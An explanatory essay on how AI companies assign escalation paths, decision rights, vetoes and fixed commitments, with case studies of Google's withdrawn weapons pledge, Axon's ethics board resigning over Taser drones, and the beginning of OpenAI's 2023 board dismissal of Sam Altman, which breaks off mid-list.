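# How AI companies decide on risk before a dispute: escalation paths, decision rights and fixed commitments

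## What escalation paths, decision rights and non-negotiables are

Companies that develop or sell artificial intelligence (AI) regularly have to decide whether a risk is acceptable, for example when a model does badly on a safety test a week before launch or a customer wants to use it for surveillance. Many companies write rules for such decisions before they face them, using three instruments. An *escalation path* is the set route for taking a concern from the person who notices it to someone with authority to act, with time limits along the way. A *decision right* is the assigned authority to make a particular decision, such as releasing a model or accepting a known risk. A *non-negotiable* is a commitment that the company fixes in advance and says it will keep even if that hurts it commercially or politically.

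Some of these rules are public. A *safety framework* is a company's published policy for assessing severe risks from its models and deciding on training and release. A *usage policy* lists what customers may do with the models. Other rules are in board charters, contracts and staff policies, which outsiders often cannot read.

Suppose a company plans to release a model on a Tuesday. On the Thursday before, an engineer finds that the tests of whether the model helps with biological weapons skipped a class of questions. She reports this through the escalation path, which gives the safety team two days to answer her. The safety team reruns the tests and writes up the results. Under the company's decision rights, the head of security and the general counsel give their views, and then one person or body decides whether to launch, delay or launch in a restricted form. A non-negotiable removes some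 of those options before the discussion starts. If the company has promised never to release a model with those tests unfinished, it only has to decide how long to delay the launch.

Real frameworks cover some of these elements better than others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades one company that has set up a Frontier AI Governance Board of four senior officers to review risk assessments and escalation decisions. Its framework also requires the company to restrict a model's deployment if it cannot reach the necessary level of safeguards. The paper gives the company 90% for having a risk committee of managers and 75% for its go/no-go rules, but zero on whether each key risk has a named owner, because the framework mentions no owners. An engineer worried about a particular risk would therefore know which board makes the final decision but not whom to tell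 first.

### Being heard, deciding, vetoing and overriding

The people involved in such a decision hold different powers.

| Power | What its holder may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input right | Be heard before a decision, without power to make or block it | The head of policy argues against a launch; the chief executive listens and launches |
| Decision right | Make the decision | The chief product officer sets the launch date |
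| Veto | Stop a decision that others would take | The head of security refuses to sign, and the launch stops |
| Override | Go ahead despite an objection or a rule against it | The board approves the launch over the head of security's refusal |

Bain & Company's *Who has the "D"?* divides decision-making into four roles: some people recommend, some must agree, some give input, and exactly one decides. The person who recommends should consider the input but need not act on it, and a companion piece from Bain adds that people who give input may not veto. Those who must agree can veto, but they then have to offer an alternative or take the issue to the person who decides. The evidence for the scheme is thin. Bain sells it, and although Bain surveyed more than 350 organisations and judged about 15% of them effective at making decisions, the survey did not test whether the scheme helps. The distinctions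 are still useful, particularly the one between a veto and the final decision, since someone higher up can still override a veto.

The strength of a veto depends on how hard it is to override. If the chief executive can reverse the head of security's refusal the same afternoon and in private, the head of security has little more than an input right. The veto is stronger if overriding it takes a board vote and a written reason, because somebody then has to take responsibility for the decision on record.

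Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide a decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out and monitoring the results. They argue that in large organisations, the people who propose and carry out decisions do not bear most of the financial consequences, so other people should approve and monitor those decisions. They make an exception for small firms, where a few people have both the relevant knowledge and most of the ownership. Fama and Jensen were concerned with shareholders' money, but their argument seems stronger for AI risk, since many of the people a bad release would hurt are neither managers nor shareholders and have no part in any of the four steps.

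### Why companies settle this before a dispute

If a company waits for a dispute before assigning these powers, a launch date or a customer's deadline is already close, and colleagues who disagree about the risk must also argue about who has the authority to rule on it.

Public disputes also harden positions. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) described a tactic in which negotiators arrange for the public to accuse them of appeasement over every small concession, so that they cannot concede. People can also lose room to concede without planning to. A chief executive who has defended a contract on television loses face by cancelling it, and employees who have signed an open letter against it lose face by backing down.

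The people making the decision also have a stake in the result. Jonas Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that a pause in development would be extremely costly, so the people involved have strong incentives to conclude that their safeguards are adequate. Researchers who want to release a model may play down a worrying test result without realizing it.

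Honest people with good aims face a version of this problem too. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott won the 2004 Nobel prize in economics partly for analysing it. In their standard example, a government sincerely wants low inflation and announces a policy to match. Employers and unions believe the announcement and agree on modest wage rises. Once wages are set, a little inflation would reduce unemployment, so the government is tempted to allow it. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the award, this can happen even when policymakers want the same things as citizens, because the constraints they face change over time. A company that sincerely intends to hold back an unsafe model is in a similar position when the model is ready and a competitor has just released its own.

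### What makes a promise hold

A company that has written a rule down may still be tempted to break it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or carries a penalty. The commitment is *credible* if others believe that the actor will follow through. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), a Nobel Prize background paper on that year's economics award, gives the example of a general who burns the bridges behind his own troops so that the enemy knows they will not retreat. It adds that commitments that can be reversed with little penalty win no large concessions from the other side. By this standard, some of what AI companies call commitments are statements of intention.

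When a company breaks a promise, the penalty is usually a loss of reputation. Schelling illustrates this with an image from the journalist Walter Lippmann, the plate-glass window of a jewellery shop, which anyone can break but not without causing an uproar. A published safety rule can protect in the same way if someone would notice it being broken. The questions to ask about any promise are therefore who can change it, how fast, and who would notice.

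A rule restrains people much less if they can rewrite it themselves. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, revised its safety framework in February 2026, one critic in the forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that a company has not committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time". *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a 2026 comparison of AI governance arrangements, similarly objects that leading AI laboratories revise their voluntary commitments unilaterally, and that when one weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow.

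How quickly a company can change a rule matters because delay gives other people a chance to object. Employees, customers and journalists have time to react if a change requires a board vote and thirty days' notice, but not if an executive can make it overnight by editing a web page.

Schelling advised tying commitments to visible acts, with precise limits and as little room for discretion as possible, so that others would notice a breach. If a limit is vague, everyone who would suffer from enforcing it can agree that nobody has crossed it. "We will publish the test results before release" avoids this problem, unlike "we will deploy responsibly." *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises from 2023 and found wide differences. On the same group of indicators, Apple got 13% and OpenAI 83%. The paper recommends clearly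 defined commitments and some means for the public to verify them, which is close to Schelling's advice.

Courts can penalize a company for breaking a commitment when the harm to its reputation may not be enough to deter it. Schelling noted that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. It is a privilege because a company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow or sign a contract, since nobody could rely on its word. A limit on use that a company writes into a contract therefore has a different standing from the same limit in a blog post.

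Firm commitments help in negotiations too. The Nobel Prize paper mentions owners who profit from having a manager with limited powers negotiate for them. A sales team with no authority to waive the usage policy is in that manager's position. The same paper warns that harmful disagreement may follow if both parties make irreversible commitments that are incompatible.

### The case against fixing rules early

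Holden Karnofsky sets out the case against rigid commitments in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He led the 2026 revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the safety framework Anthropic first published in 2023. In his view, a rigid commitment makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if it predicted the future correctly, but gets in the way of doing the right thing if it didn't. Employees who find a rule unreasonable may also focus on meeting its exact wording and forget its purpose.

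Karnofsky's most troubling point is that people could gain from not finding a risk. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic would have had to slow down or pause if it found that a model had crossed certain capability lines. He reports "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. He is defending his own work, but the admission is unflattering to his employer, which makes it easier to believe. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund largely agree with him. They think it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave in place a promise it will not follow. But they also say that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model without adequate safeguards, because the promise had raised the reputational stakes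 of doing so.

Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models resist *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, better than they would have without something like the RSP. Many departments had to cooperate, and they all knew from the published goal that the leadership wanted it. He concludes that targets work when they are ambitious but achievable. This fits Schelling's advice to break one large threat into a series of small ones, because people doubt that anyone will carry out a threat that is ruinous to both sides. A rule whose first step is a two-week delay and a report to the board is probably easier to keep than one whose only step is to stop the company, and it gives people less reason to ignore a bad result.

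The objection about foresight also applies much less to rules about who decides than to thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which depend on guesses about future technology. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, observe that governance structures and escalation authorities change infrequently. Such rules can still go unfollowed in practice. Schuett warns of a box-ticking mindset in which staff comply with a safety framework only superficially.

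### Who holds these powers inside a company

The chief executive runs the company and holds most decision rights unless a rule gives them to someone else. The board of directors oversees the chief executive and can usually dismiss them. Boards often hand a subject such as audit or safety to a committee of a few directors. Below the chief executive, a safety team tests models and designs safeguards, while legal and compliance staff advise on the law and company policy. Outside advisers, such as an ethics board of academics, generally have input rights at most.

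The board has the most formal power but often the least information, because its non-executive members work part-time and, as Schuett notes, depend on executives who may tell the board what they think it wants to hear.

The *three-lines model* is a common way to arrange these roles for managing risk. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, publishes the model and updated it in 2020. The first line is the people who make and deliver the product and remain responsible for managing its risks. The second line gives them expert help, and monitors and challenges them. The third line is *internal audit*, a unit independent of management that checks whether the risk controls work and reports to the board. The board hires and fires the head of internal audit and can meet that person without management present.

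Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, applied the model to AI companies. He put research leads and product managers in the first line, under an executive such as the chief technology officer, and risk managers in the second. Legal staff belong to the second line if they only advise, but to the first if they are responsible for ensuring compliance. Schuett generally advises against putting safety, ethics and policy teams in the second line, because they rarely see risk management as their job.

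The IIA says the second line is "never fully independent from management", whatever its reporting lines. This matters for any company that relies on its safety team as the main check on a launch, because the team can report directly to the board, as the IIA's model allows, and still work for the people it is supposed to challenge. Internal audit does not have this problem, and Gomez and colleagues include decision rights, escalation and override controls among the things it could examine.

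In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, which Schuett cites, 75% said their organisation followed the model. In 2022, he found no public sign that the big technology companies or the AI research laboratories did. He also passes on a common criticism, that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The model is a good guide to where a person stands in a company, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk in any industry.

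With so little research on whether these structures work, the best evidence comes from disputes that put them under strain. Four questions apply to each such case:

1. What had the company written down before the dispute, in what words, and who could change it?
2. Who in fact decided, whether or not that person or body held the right on paper?
3. What pressure came, and did it come from employees, a customer, a government or a commercial deadline?
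4. What happened, and would it have happened without the rule?

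## Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons, 2018 to 2026

Google wrote its best-known fixed commitment, the pledge not to build AI for weapons, during a dispute. In 2018 the company was a partner in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage. Nolan (2026) describes the analysis as part of the military's process for choosing targets. By early April more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter of protest to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018). They wanted Google to cancel Maven and to "draft, publicize and enforce a clear policy" against ever building warfare technology, as quoted in the Software Ethics Casebook.

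In May the number of signatures rose to nearly 4,000, and about a dozen employees resigned. Gizmodo (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. One employee who resigned said they had grown less and less impressed with how the company listened to concerns.

Two weeks later, after meeting employees, Google announced that it would adopt ethical principles for AI and would not seek another Maven contract when the current one expired in 2019, according to Privacy International's *Google employees resign to protest work for US military*. Employees had asked Google to cancel the contract. By deciding to let it expire instead, Google gave up future work without having to break the contract.

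### What Google promised

Pichai published the AI Principles on 7 June 2018. They began with seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety, and ended with a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue". Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reprints the list, which had four entries:

1. technology likely to cause overall harm, unless Google believes the benefits substantially outweigh the risks;
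2. weapons, and other technology made or used mainly "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people";
3. technology for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms";
4. technology whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The weapons entry was the firmest on Google's list of things it would never do. Peter Asaro, a media scholar who had co-written an academics' letter against Google's military work, called it "really strong" in comments reprinted in Stanford CIS's *Google just released a set of ethical principles*. He thought the surveillance entry was too loose because nobody had settled whose norms counted. The entry on overall harm is barely a prohibition, since it only commits Google to weighing harms against benefits.

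The pledge was also narrower than the policy the staff had asked for. Pichai said Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018). A general-purpose product that soldiers used could fall outside the weapons entry.

Pichai called the principles "concrete standards" that would affect business decisions, as Coldewey reported in *Google introduces 'AI principles' that prohibit its use in weapons* (2018). But Google added below the list that "this list may evolve" as its experience deepened. It set no notice period for changes and did not name anyone who had to approve them.

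### How Google reviewed projects

A list like this needs someone to decide what counts as a weapon. Six months after publishing it, Google described a review structure for new projects, products and deals, with three groups:

- a "responsible innovation" team of researchers, ethicists, lawyers and human rights specialists, which ran daily operations and made the first assessment;
- senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, who advised on the technology and its uses;
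- a council of senior executives, which took the hardest cases and those affecting several products.

A review usually started with the people building the product. Google's *The AI Principles Review Process* says that any team could ask for advice and that reviewers also looked through a pipeline of research papers and product ideas. They assessed the scale of the possible benefits and harms, consulted specialists, applied precedents and decided whether Google should pursue the application. Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* says that by 2022 a review could end in approval, approval with conditions or refusal. New applications that might affect several product areas went to the Advanced Technology Review Council, where senior leaders from research, product and business made the final decision. The cloud division, which sells computing to outside customers, had its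 own review committee.

So reviewers could veto ordinary cases, and executives decided the major ones. Google also set up an outside advisory group in 2019 but dissolved it within weeks. None of these descriptions includes a way for an engineer to object to another team's contract, as most people who signed the Maven letter were doing.

Teams seem to have used the review process unevenly at first. Blake Lemoine, then a Google engineer, told Tech Brew (2022) that some teams, such as YouTube, sought ethics reviews but were exceptions. By 2023 Google said it was reviewing all generative AI projects, paying particular attention to areas including government work and surveillance.

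Google's own figures count its reviews but don't show how many ended in refusal. The company reported more than 100 reviews by the end of 2018 and "thousands" between 2019 and 2022. It then said it had more than doubled its reviews in 2023, to more than 500, which implies roughly 250 or fewer in 2022. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier "thousands" unless Google changed what it counted.

The clearest refusal that Google publicised was its 2018 decision not to offer other developers a general-purpose facial recognition service, "despite potential business opportunities" (Google, *2021 AI Principles Progress Update*, 2021). The decision is decent evidence that the principles could stop a product people would have paid for.

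In early 2024 Google broke up its responsible innovation team. The team's founder, Jen Gennai, left, and 90% of the staff moved to the trust and safety team, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. According to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details. Google's list of forbidden applications was still on its website at that point.

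### How the list disappeared

Google removed the pledge on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced new principles in the Google blog post *Responsible AI*. Three "core tenets" replaced the old text: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress.

Hassabis and Manyika gave several reasons. AI had grown from a niche research subject into a technology that billions of people use. Governments and standards bodies had since published principles that companies could use as guidance. There was also a global competition for leadership in AI. They believed that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security".

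Google kept parts of the old list in softer form. The post says that Google will stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and will assess whether benefits substantially outweigh risks. Both commitments call for judgement. Google did not replace its specific promises on weapons and surveillance, which included the one that an outsider could most easily have checked.

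The post did not mention the deletion. Bloomberg's reporters found it by comparing the page with earlier screenshots (Love, Solon and Alba, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, 2025). When AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred the news agency to the same blog post, according to Fortune (2025). None of these accounts describes Google consulting employees beforehand.

The process was minimal. Executives both wrote and removed the list, and there was no public notice period during which anyone could object to its removal. People noticed within a day, after the change had been made. Two weeks later, Senator Markey's office (2025) published a letter to Pichai complaining that the new text gave no guidelines on what Google would or would not develop. The letter asked for written answers, but Google did not restore the list.

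In July 2025 Google announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, which Kelly (2025), in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, described as support for the department's AI office. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed similar deals. The purpose is clearer in the contract papers, which a lawsuit brought to light. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage", for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on responsible AI.

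### The 2026 terms and the staff response

On 27 April 2026, Google employees published a letter urging Pichai to refuse classified military work. Signature counts that day and the next ranged from 560 to more than 600. Within hours, reports emerged that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", as The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* recounts. Google told Business Insider that the agreement amended an existing contract, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

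Accounts of the contract's limits differ. IBTimes UK writes that the contract bars autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight. A later report in The Next Web calls these limits advisory and adds that the government can ask Google to adjust the models' safety settings. The limits seem more likely to be advisory, because the contract also denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Google therefore has at most an input right on autonomous weapons, meaning it can express a view but cannot veto a lawful decision to use them.

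Google's spokesperson said the company remained committed to the consensus that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight", and called the deal a responsible way to support national security. It is unclear how Google could check whether its AI was being used in these ways. The Intercept found a section on "System Oversight", entirely blacked out, in OpenAI's amended contract, but no such section in the Google documents. This is only weak evidence that Google lacks an oversight provision, because the government had not yet released the company's classified-network agreement.

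Google kept the deal, though employees continued to protest after it was signed. The letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May, according to PixelMind AI's *1,000 Google Workers Sign Letter Against Pentagon AI Deal*. In June a Google director resigned, saying that management had lost its moral compass, as Collins reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (2026). By August several employees had publicly given the deal as their reason for leaving, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, resigned in October, as Biddle reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026). The BBC spoke to others at DeepMind who had resigned or were leaving, in a report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

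The 2026 protest failed where a similar one had succeeded in 2018, partly because it was smaller, in a workforce that had more than doubled. Nolan sees a loss of staff leverage. Refusing had also become riskier for Google. In 2018 it only had to let a contract lapse, but in 2026 the government had just designated Anthropic a supply chain risk for insisting on limits in its own contract, and rivals were ready to sign. On 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies with classified-network agreements, including Google, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

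### Did the pledge work while it lasted?

The list stood for six years and eight months. One reading is that it worked, because Google kept its promise about weapons until it openly changed its policy. Another is that Google kept the promise only while it had little to lose by doing so.

Maven supports neither reading, because Google decided not to renew it a week before the principles existed. The best early test was in October 2018, when Google withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit the principles, and that parts of the contract went beyond its government certifications. It might well have lost the bid anyway, so JEDI counts in the pledge's favour, but by much less than the size of the contract suggests.

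The Pentagon later replaced JEDI with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a $9 billion programme that it split among four suppliers in December 2022. Google was one of them, and its pledge was still in force. The contract probably didn't breach the pledge, since renting out general-purpose computing is not building a weapon. But it shows that the pledge left a lot of military business open, so Google had to give up little to keep it. By early 2025 the company wanted to expand its government work beyond that programme, according to EMARKETER's *Google reverses DEI commitments as it expands government ties*. Google dropped the pledge at about the same time.

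The next contract, worth $200 million, can't explain the removal by itself. It was less than 0.1% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue of about $350 billion. If Google had commercial reasons, it was more likely concerned about much larger government business later, or about being the only big supplier that publicly objected to defence work. Google has not said so, and the timing is only suggestive.

Some form of internal review outlasted the pledge and could still stop a deal, which complicates the cynical reading. In February 2026, a year after removing the list, Google dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest for drone-swarm technology following an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web, which cites Bloomberg. The contest was for a system made for a military purpose, the kind of project the 2018 list had most plainly ruled out, while the sale of a general-purpose model went through.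 Google had already drawn this distinction in its 2018 principles, under which reviewers had to consider whether it was supplying general-purpose tools or custom solutions. The 2025 post has nearly the same test.

The pledge probably did keep Google from building weapons to order, at least in the early years. Google removed it nearly fifteen months before the April 2026 deal with the military, so it was never tested against a customer who wanted a general-purpose model with no binding limits on its use. If the pledge had still been on the website, the deal might have gone ahead anyway, but Google would have had to either explain how a model that the military could use for any lawful purpose was compatible with the pledge, or delete the pledge while hundreds of its employees were already protesting.

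## Axon's ethics board and the Taser drone, 2022

At Google, senior executives decided the hardest cases themselves. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and is the dominant US supplier of police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board of outside advisers in 2018. The board had a right to give input but no veto. In May 2022 it voted against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. Less than three weeks later, Axon announced that it would develop such drones anyway, for a use the board had never evaluated.

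### What Axon promised the board

According to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), the board had eleven members, with backgrounds in fields such as computer science, privacy, civil liberties and law enforcement. Axon picked the first members, and existing members had to ratify later ones. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two annual meetings, though some declined the meeting fee or gave it to charity. The board's job was to advise on policing technology, "not to formally approve particular products".

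The board's charter was a short list of operating principles, all of them promises from Axon to the board. Axon would give the board a chance to discuss any new police technology that might carry substantial ethical risks, and would discuss products that raised ethical concerns before launching them. It would also explain how its algorithms worked, what data it had trained them on and how people might misuse them. The list did not specify how much time the board would get or what would happen if Axon skipped a step.

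Any Axon employee could also escalate an ethical concern, either to a liaison outside the AI team's chain of command or to a board member who acted as ombudsperson.

Board members signed non-disclosure agreements so that Axon could show them unfinished products. They could discuss a product once Axon had made it public. Some civil rights advocates declined Axon's invitation to join, partly because of these agreements.

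### Advice that Axon took

The board's best-known advice was about face recognition. In 2019 it concluded that the technology was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras and performed worse on women, young people and people of colour. It asked Axon to commit to not developing face-matching products. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, agreed not to sell them on body cameras for the time being. Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025) quotes him as saying the technology "raises serious ethical concerns".

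Axon probably gave up little by doing this. The company had told the board that nobody there was working on putting face matching into a product, and camera batteries could not have supported continuous scanning through an officer's shift. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) says that Axon also withdrew a new tool for collecting data from social media sites, which is a better sign of the board's influence. It also says that Axon rejected the board's advice on some other occasions, but does not describe them.

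### A year of review and an 8–4 vote

In 2021 Axon told its ethics board about ION, a Taser module that police could attach to a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes how the board spent more than a year on the proposal and considered only the use it found most persuasive. Tasers reach only 25 feet, so officers facing an armed person often use a gun instead. If a drone could carry the Taser closer, that person might survive.

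The board first designed the safest pilot programme it could. A human would make every decision to fire, and the weapon would stay locked until a supervisor had confirmed that firing complied with the rules. Legislators would have to authorise the drones before police used them, and Axon could disable them if a police force misused them. Members then voted on whether Axon should run this pilot, assuming it would adopt every safeguard.

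In May 2022, Axon's ethics board voted eight to four against a trial of the Taser drone (the Policing Project's *Report on Axon's Project ION* gives the date). The four supporters pointed out that American police had shot and killed more than a thousand people in the past year, and thought a trial in a few cities was worth the risk. The majority took the possible benefit seriously but doubted that the safeguards would hold outside a model police force. The United States has some 18,000 police agencies, which vary widely in quality. Officers who lose their jobs for misconduct at one agency often find work at another, so a company that vets the agency still doesn't know who will end up operating the weapon.

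Research on ordinary Tasers was inconclusive. One study of the Chicago police found that overall use of force rose by 10% after officers received Tasers, and that firearm use did not fall. But incidents fell after Axon changed its training materials.

The board members knew Axon might go ahead regardless, which is one reason they had been firm about the safeguards. Axon had agreed to let them publish a full report. They had only begun writing it, and had not yet explained their reasons to Axon, when the company made its announcement.

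### The announcement after Uvalde

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 21 children and teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Smith announced that Axon was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. The drones might sit behind covers in school ceilings until a remote operator launched one, guided by the school's cameras. Axon said it would have a working proof of concept the following year. Smith had been promoting the idea since at least 2019, when he described it in a book, according to Fortune (2022).

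Axon told the board about the announcement shortly before making it, and members objected strongly. Barry Friedman, a law professor and the board's former chair, said in The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), "I begged Rick not to go public."

Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June. Some news reports count thirteen members (Henriquez, 2022, *Axon Ethics Board members resign after company announces plans*), but twelve matches the number of votes cast. Only eight members had voted against the pilot, so at least one who supported it must have resigned too. That suggests Axon's treatment of the board mattered as much to the members who resigned as the drone itself.

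The resigning members accused Axon of bypassing its commitment to consult them, and they also objected to the plan itself. For years they had warned Axon against persistent real-time surveillance, which the school cameras would require. They saw no realistic chance that the drones would stop mass shootings, partly because attackers often wear body armour, which can make a Taser ineffective. The timing also made many of them feel that Axon was exploiting the tragedy.

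Smith rejected that last charge. He said he was pressing ahead because the drone might save lives, and that the idea belonged in the public conversation about school safety, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). But he paused the project at about the time of the resignations. Axon said the announcement had been "intended to initiate a conversation", in a statement quoted in Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022).

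Smith also defended the board's lack of power. He argued that if the board had governing rights over the company, Axon would have to appoint more people with views favourable to the police, which would defeat the board's purpose. He has a point, because a company can more easily invite its critics if they can't block its products. But his argument doesn't address the members' complaint. They had accepted that they were only advisers, and they wanted Axon to consult them before it announced a new use for the weapon.

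Whether Axon broke its written promise depends partly on which sentence of its operating principles one applies. The principles, as the board printed them in 2019, required a discussion before *launching* a product, and Axon had launched nothing. They also promised the board a chance to discuss the pros and cons whenever Axon was *considering* a risky new technology. The board had discussed school shootings only briefly as a possible use and had never evaluated it. The members' reading is more convincing, because the board had spent its year of review on a very different use of the weapon. A rule that named public announcements and set a minimum review period would have left much less room for disagreement.

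### Google's council of 2019

Smith assumes that a board without power can have a mixed membership. Google had trouble forming such a board in 2019. In March, it announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to advise it on questions raised by its AI Principles. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council a little over a week after announcing it, before it had met.

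Google's dispute was about who should be on its council, so Google never found out whether it would follow the council's advice. Axon had faced a milder version of the same problem when civil rights advocates refused to join its board, but the board began its work anyway.

### Did the resignations stop the drone?

They stopped the school plan in the form Smith had announced, but Axon kept working on the idea. Friedman and colleagues reported in January 2023 that Smith was trying to build public acceptance of armed drones. That July, Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. In September, more than a year after the pause, a spokesperson told The Markup that Axon was still researching the Taser drone but did not have one for sale.

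Some shareholders also objected, and the Jubitz Family Foundation proposed that Axon discontinue the drones. Axon replied that, by its own estimate, police could have used a less-lethal drone in 57% of the fatal police shootings it had analysed. The company did not share the analysis when The Markup asked about it.

Axon has since moved much further into other kinds of drones. In November 2026 it announced a $1.2 billion deal with the manufacturer Skydio to become the exclusive distributor of its drones to police in the United States and Canada (Roebuck, 2026, *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*). Police send these drones ahead to emergencies to cut response times. The deal would give Axon a ready sales channel if it revived the Taser drone, but it isn't evidence that Axon has done so.

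"Delayed" is therefore a safer description than "stopped". The resignations were probably a major reason for the delay, since the pause came within days of the announcement and Friedman and colleagues say Axon paused in light of the resignations. Protests on social media added to the pressure. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also thanked people who had taken part in them, and described the plan as thwarted "for now" (EFF (2022)).

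Resigning gave the advisers a kind of influence that voting had not given them. Their names had lent Axon credibility, and nine of them resigned together with a joint explanation. They could explain their reasons so freely because Axon had already made the project public, which released them from much of their duty of confidentiality. If Axon had developed the school drone quietly, they could still have resigned, but they would have needed the company's permission to describe what they were resigning over.

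Outside advisers can do this only once, though, and they lose their access when they do. The board disbanded soon afterwards, and in September 2022 Axon replaced it with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. Axon calls the council independent, but an Axon executive vice president leads it, and when The Markup looked a year later, the company had not published its operating principles. The council reviews a limited number of early-stage products each year, according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*. The old board couldn't review everything either, but Axon had promised in writing to bring it the risky cases.

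### Face recognition returns, 2025

Axon also reversed the board's best-known success in December 2025, when it began testing face recognition on body cameras with the police in Edmonton, Canada. The trial compared faces with watch lists of about 7,000 people. Around 50 officers wore the cameras but received no alerts, and staff analysed the matches later. Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, called it early-stage research and "not a launch". He wrote that the technology had become significantly more accurate, and that Axon was proceeding with insights from the new council.

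Axon didn't break a promise, because Smith had only agreed to hold off for the time being. The old board had also left room to reconsider, but only if the technology became far more accurate and worked equally well across races, genders and other groups. Axon probably hasn't met this condition. The company acknowledged in a statement to the Associated Press, whose report Sentinel Colorado carried, that distance, lighting and angle can make face recognition disproportionately less accurate for people with darker skin.

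The board had also wanted open, democratic debate before any police force adopted the technology. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy risk assessment on the day Axon and the police announced the trial. Almost a year later, R Street Institute's *How Sheriffs Can Get Body Camera AI Right* (2026) still described real-time face scans as limited and controversial.

In 2019, when Friedman was on the ethics board, the board reported that Axon had never refused it information. In 2025, he called on Axon through a news agency to disclose its evaluations of the technology.

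## OpenAI's board and the dismissal of its chief executive, 2023

Unlike Axon's advisers, who had no power over the company, OpenAI's board had full legal control. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

### A board with no duty to investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm to raise money but left the nonprofit's board in control of both. Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 but held only a minority stake in the for-profit arm and had no seat on the board. The directors owed their loyalty to the mission, not to investors. When it announced the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) noted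 that most directors were independent and that the independent directors held no equity.

Under the bylaws, a majority of the board could remove any director without warning or a formal meeting. Three departures earlier in 2023 had left six directors:

- Altman himself;
- Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chairman;
- Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist;
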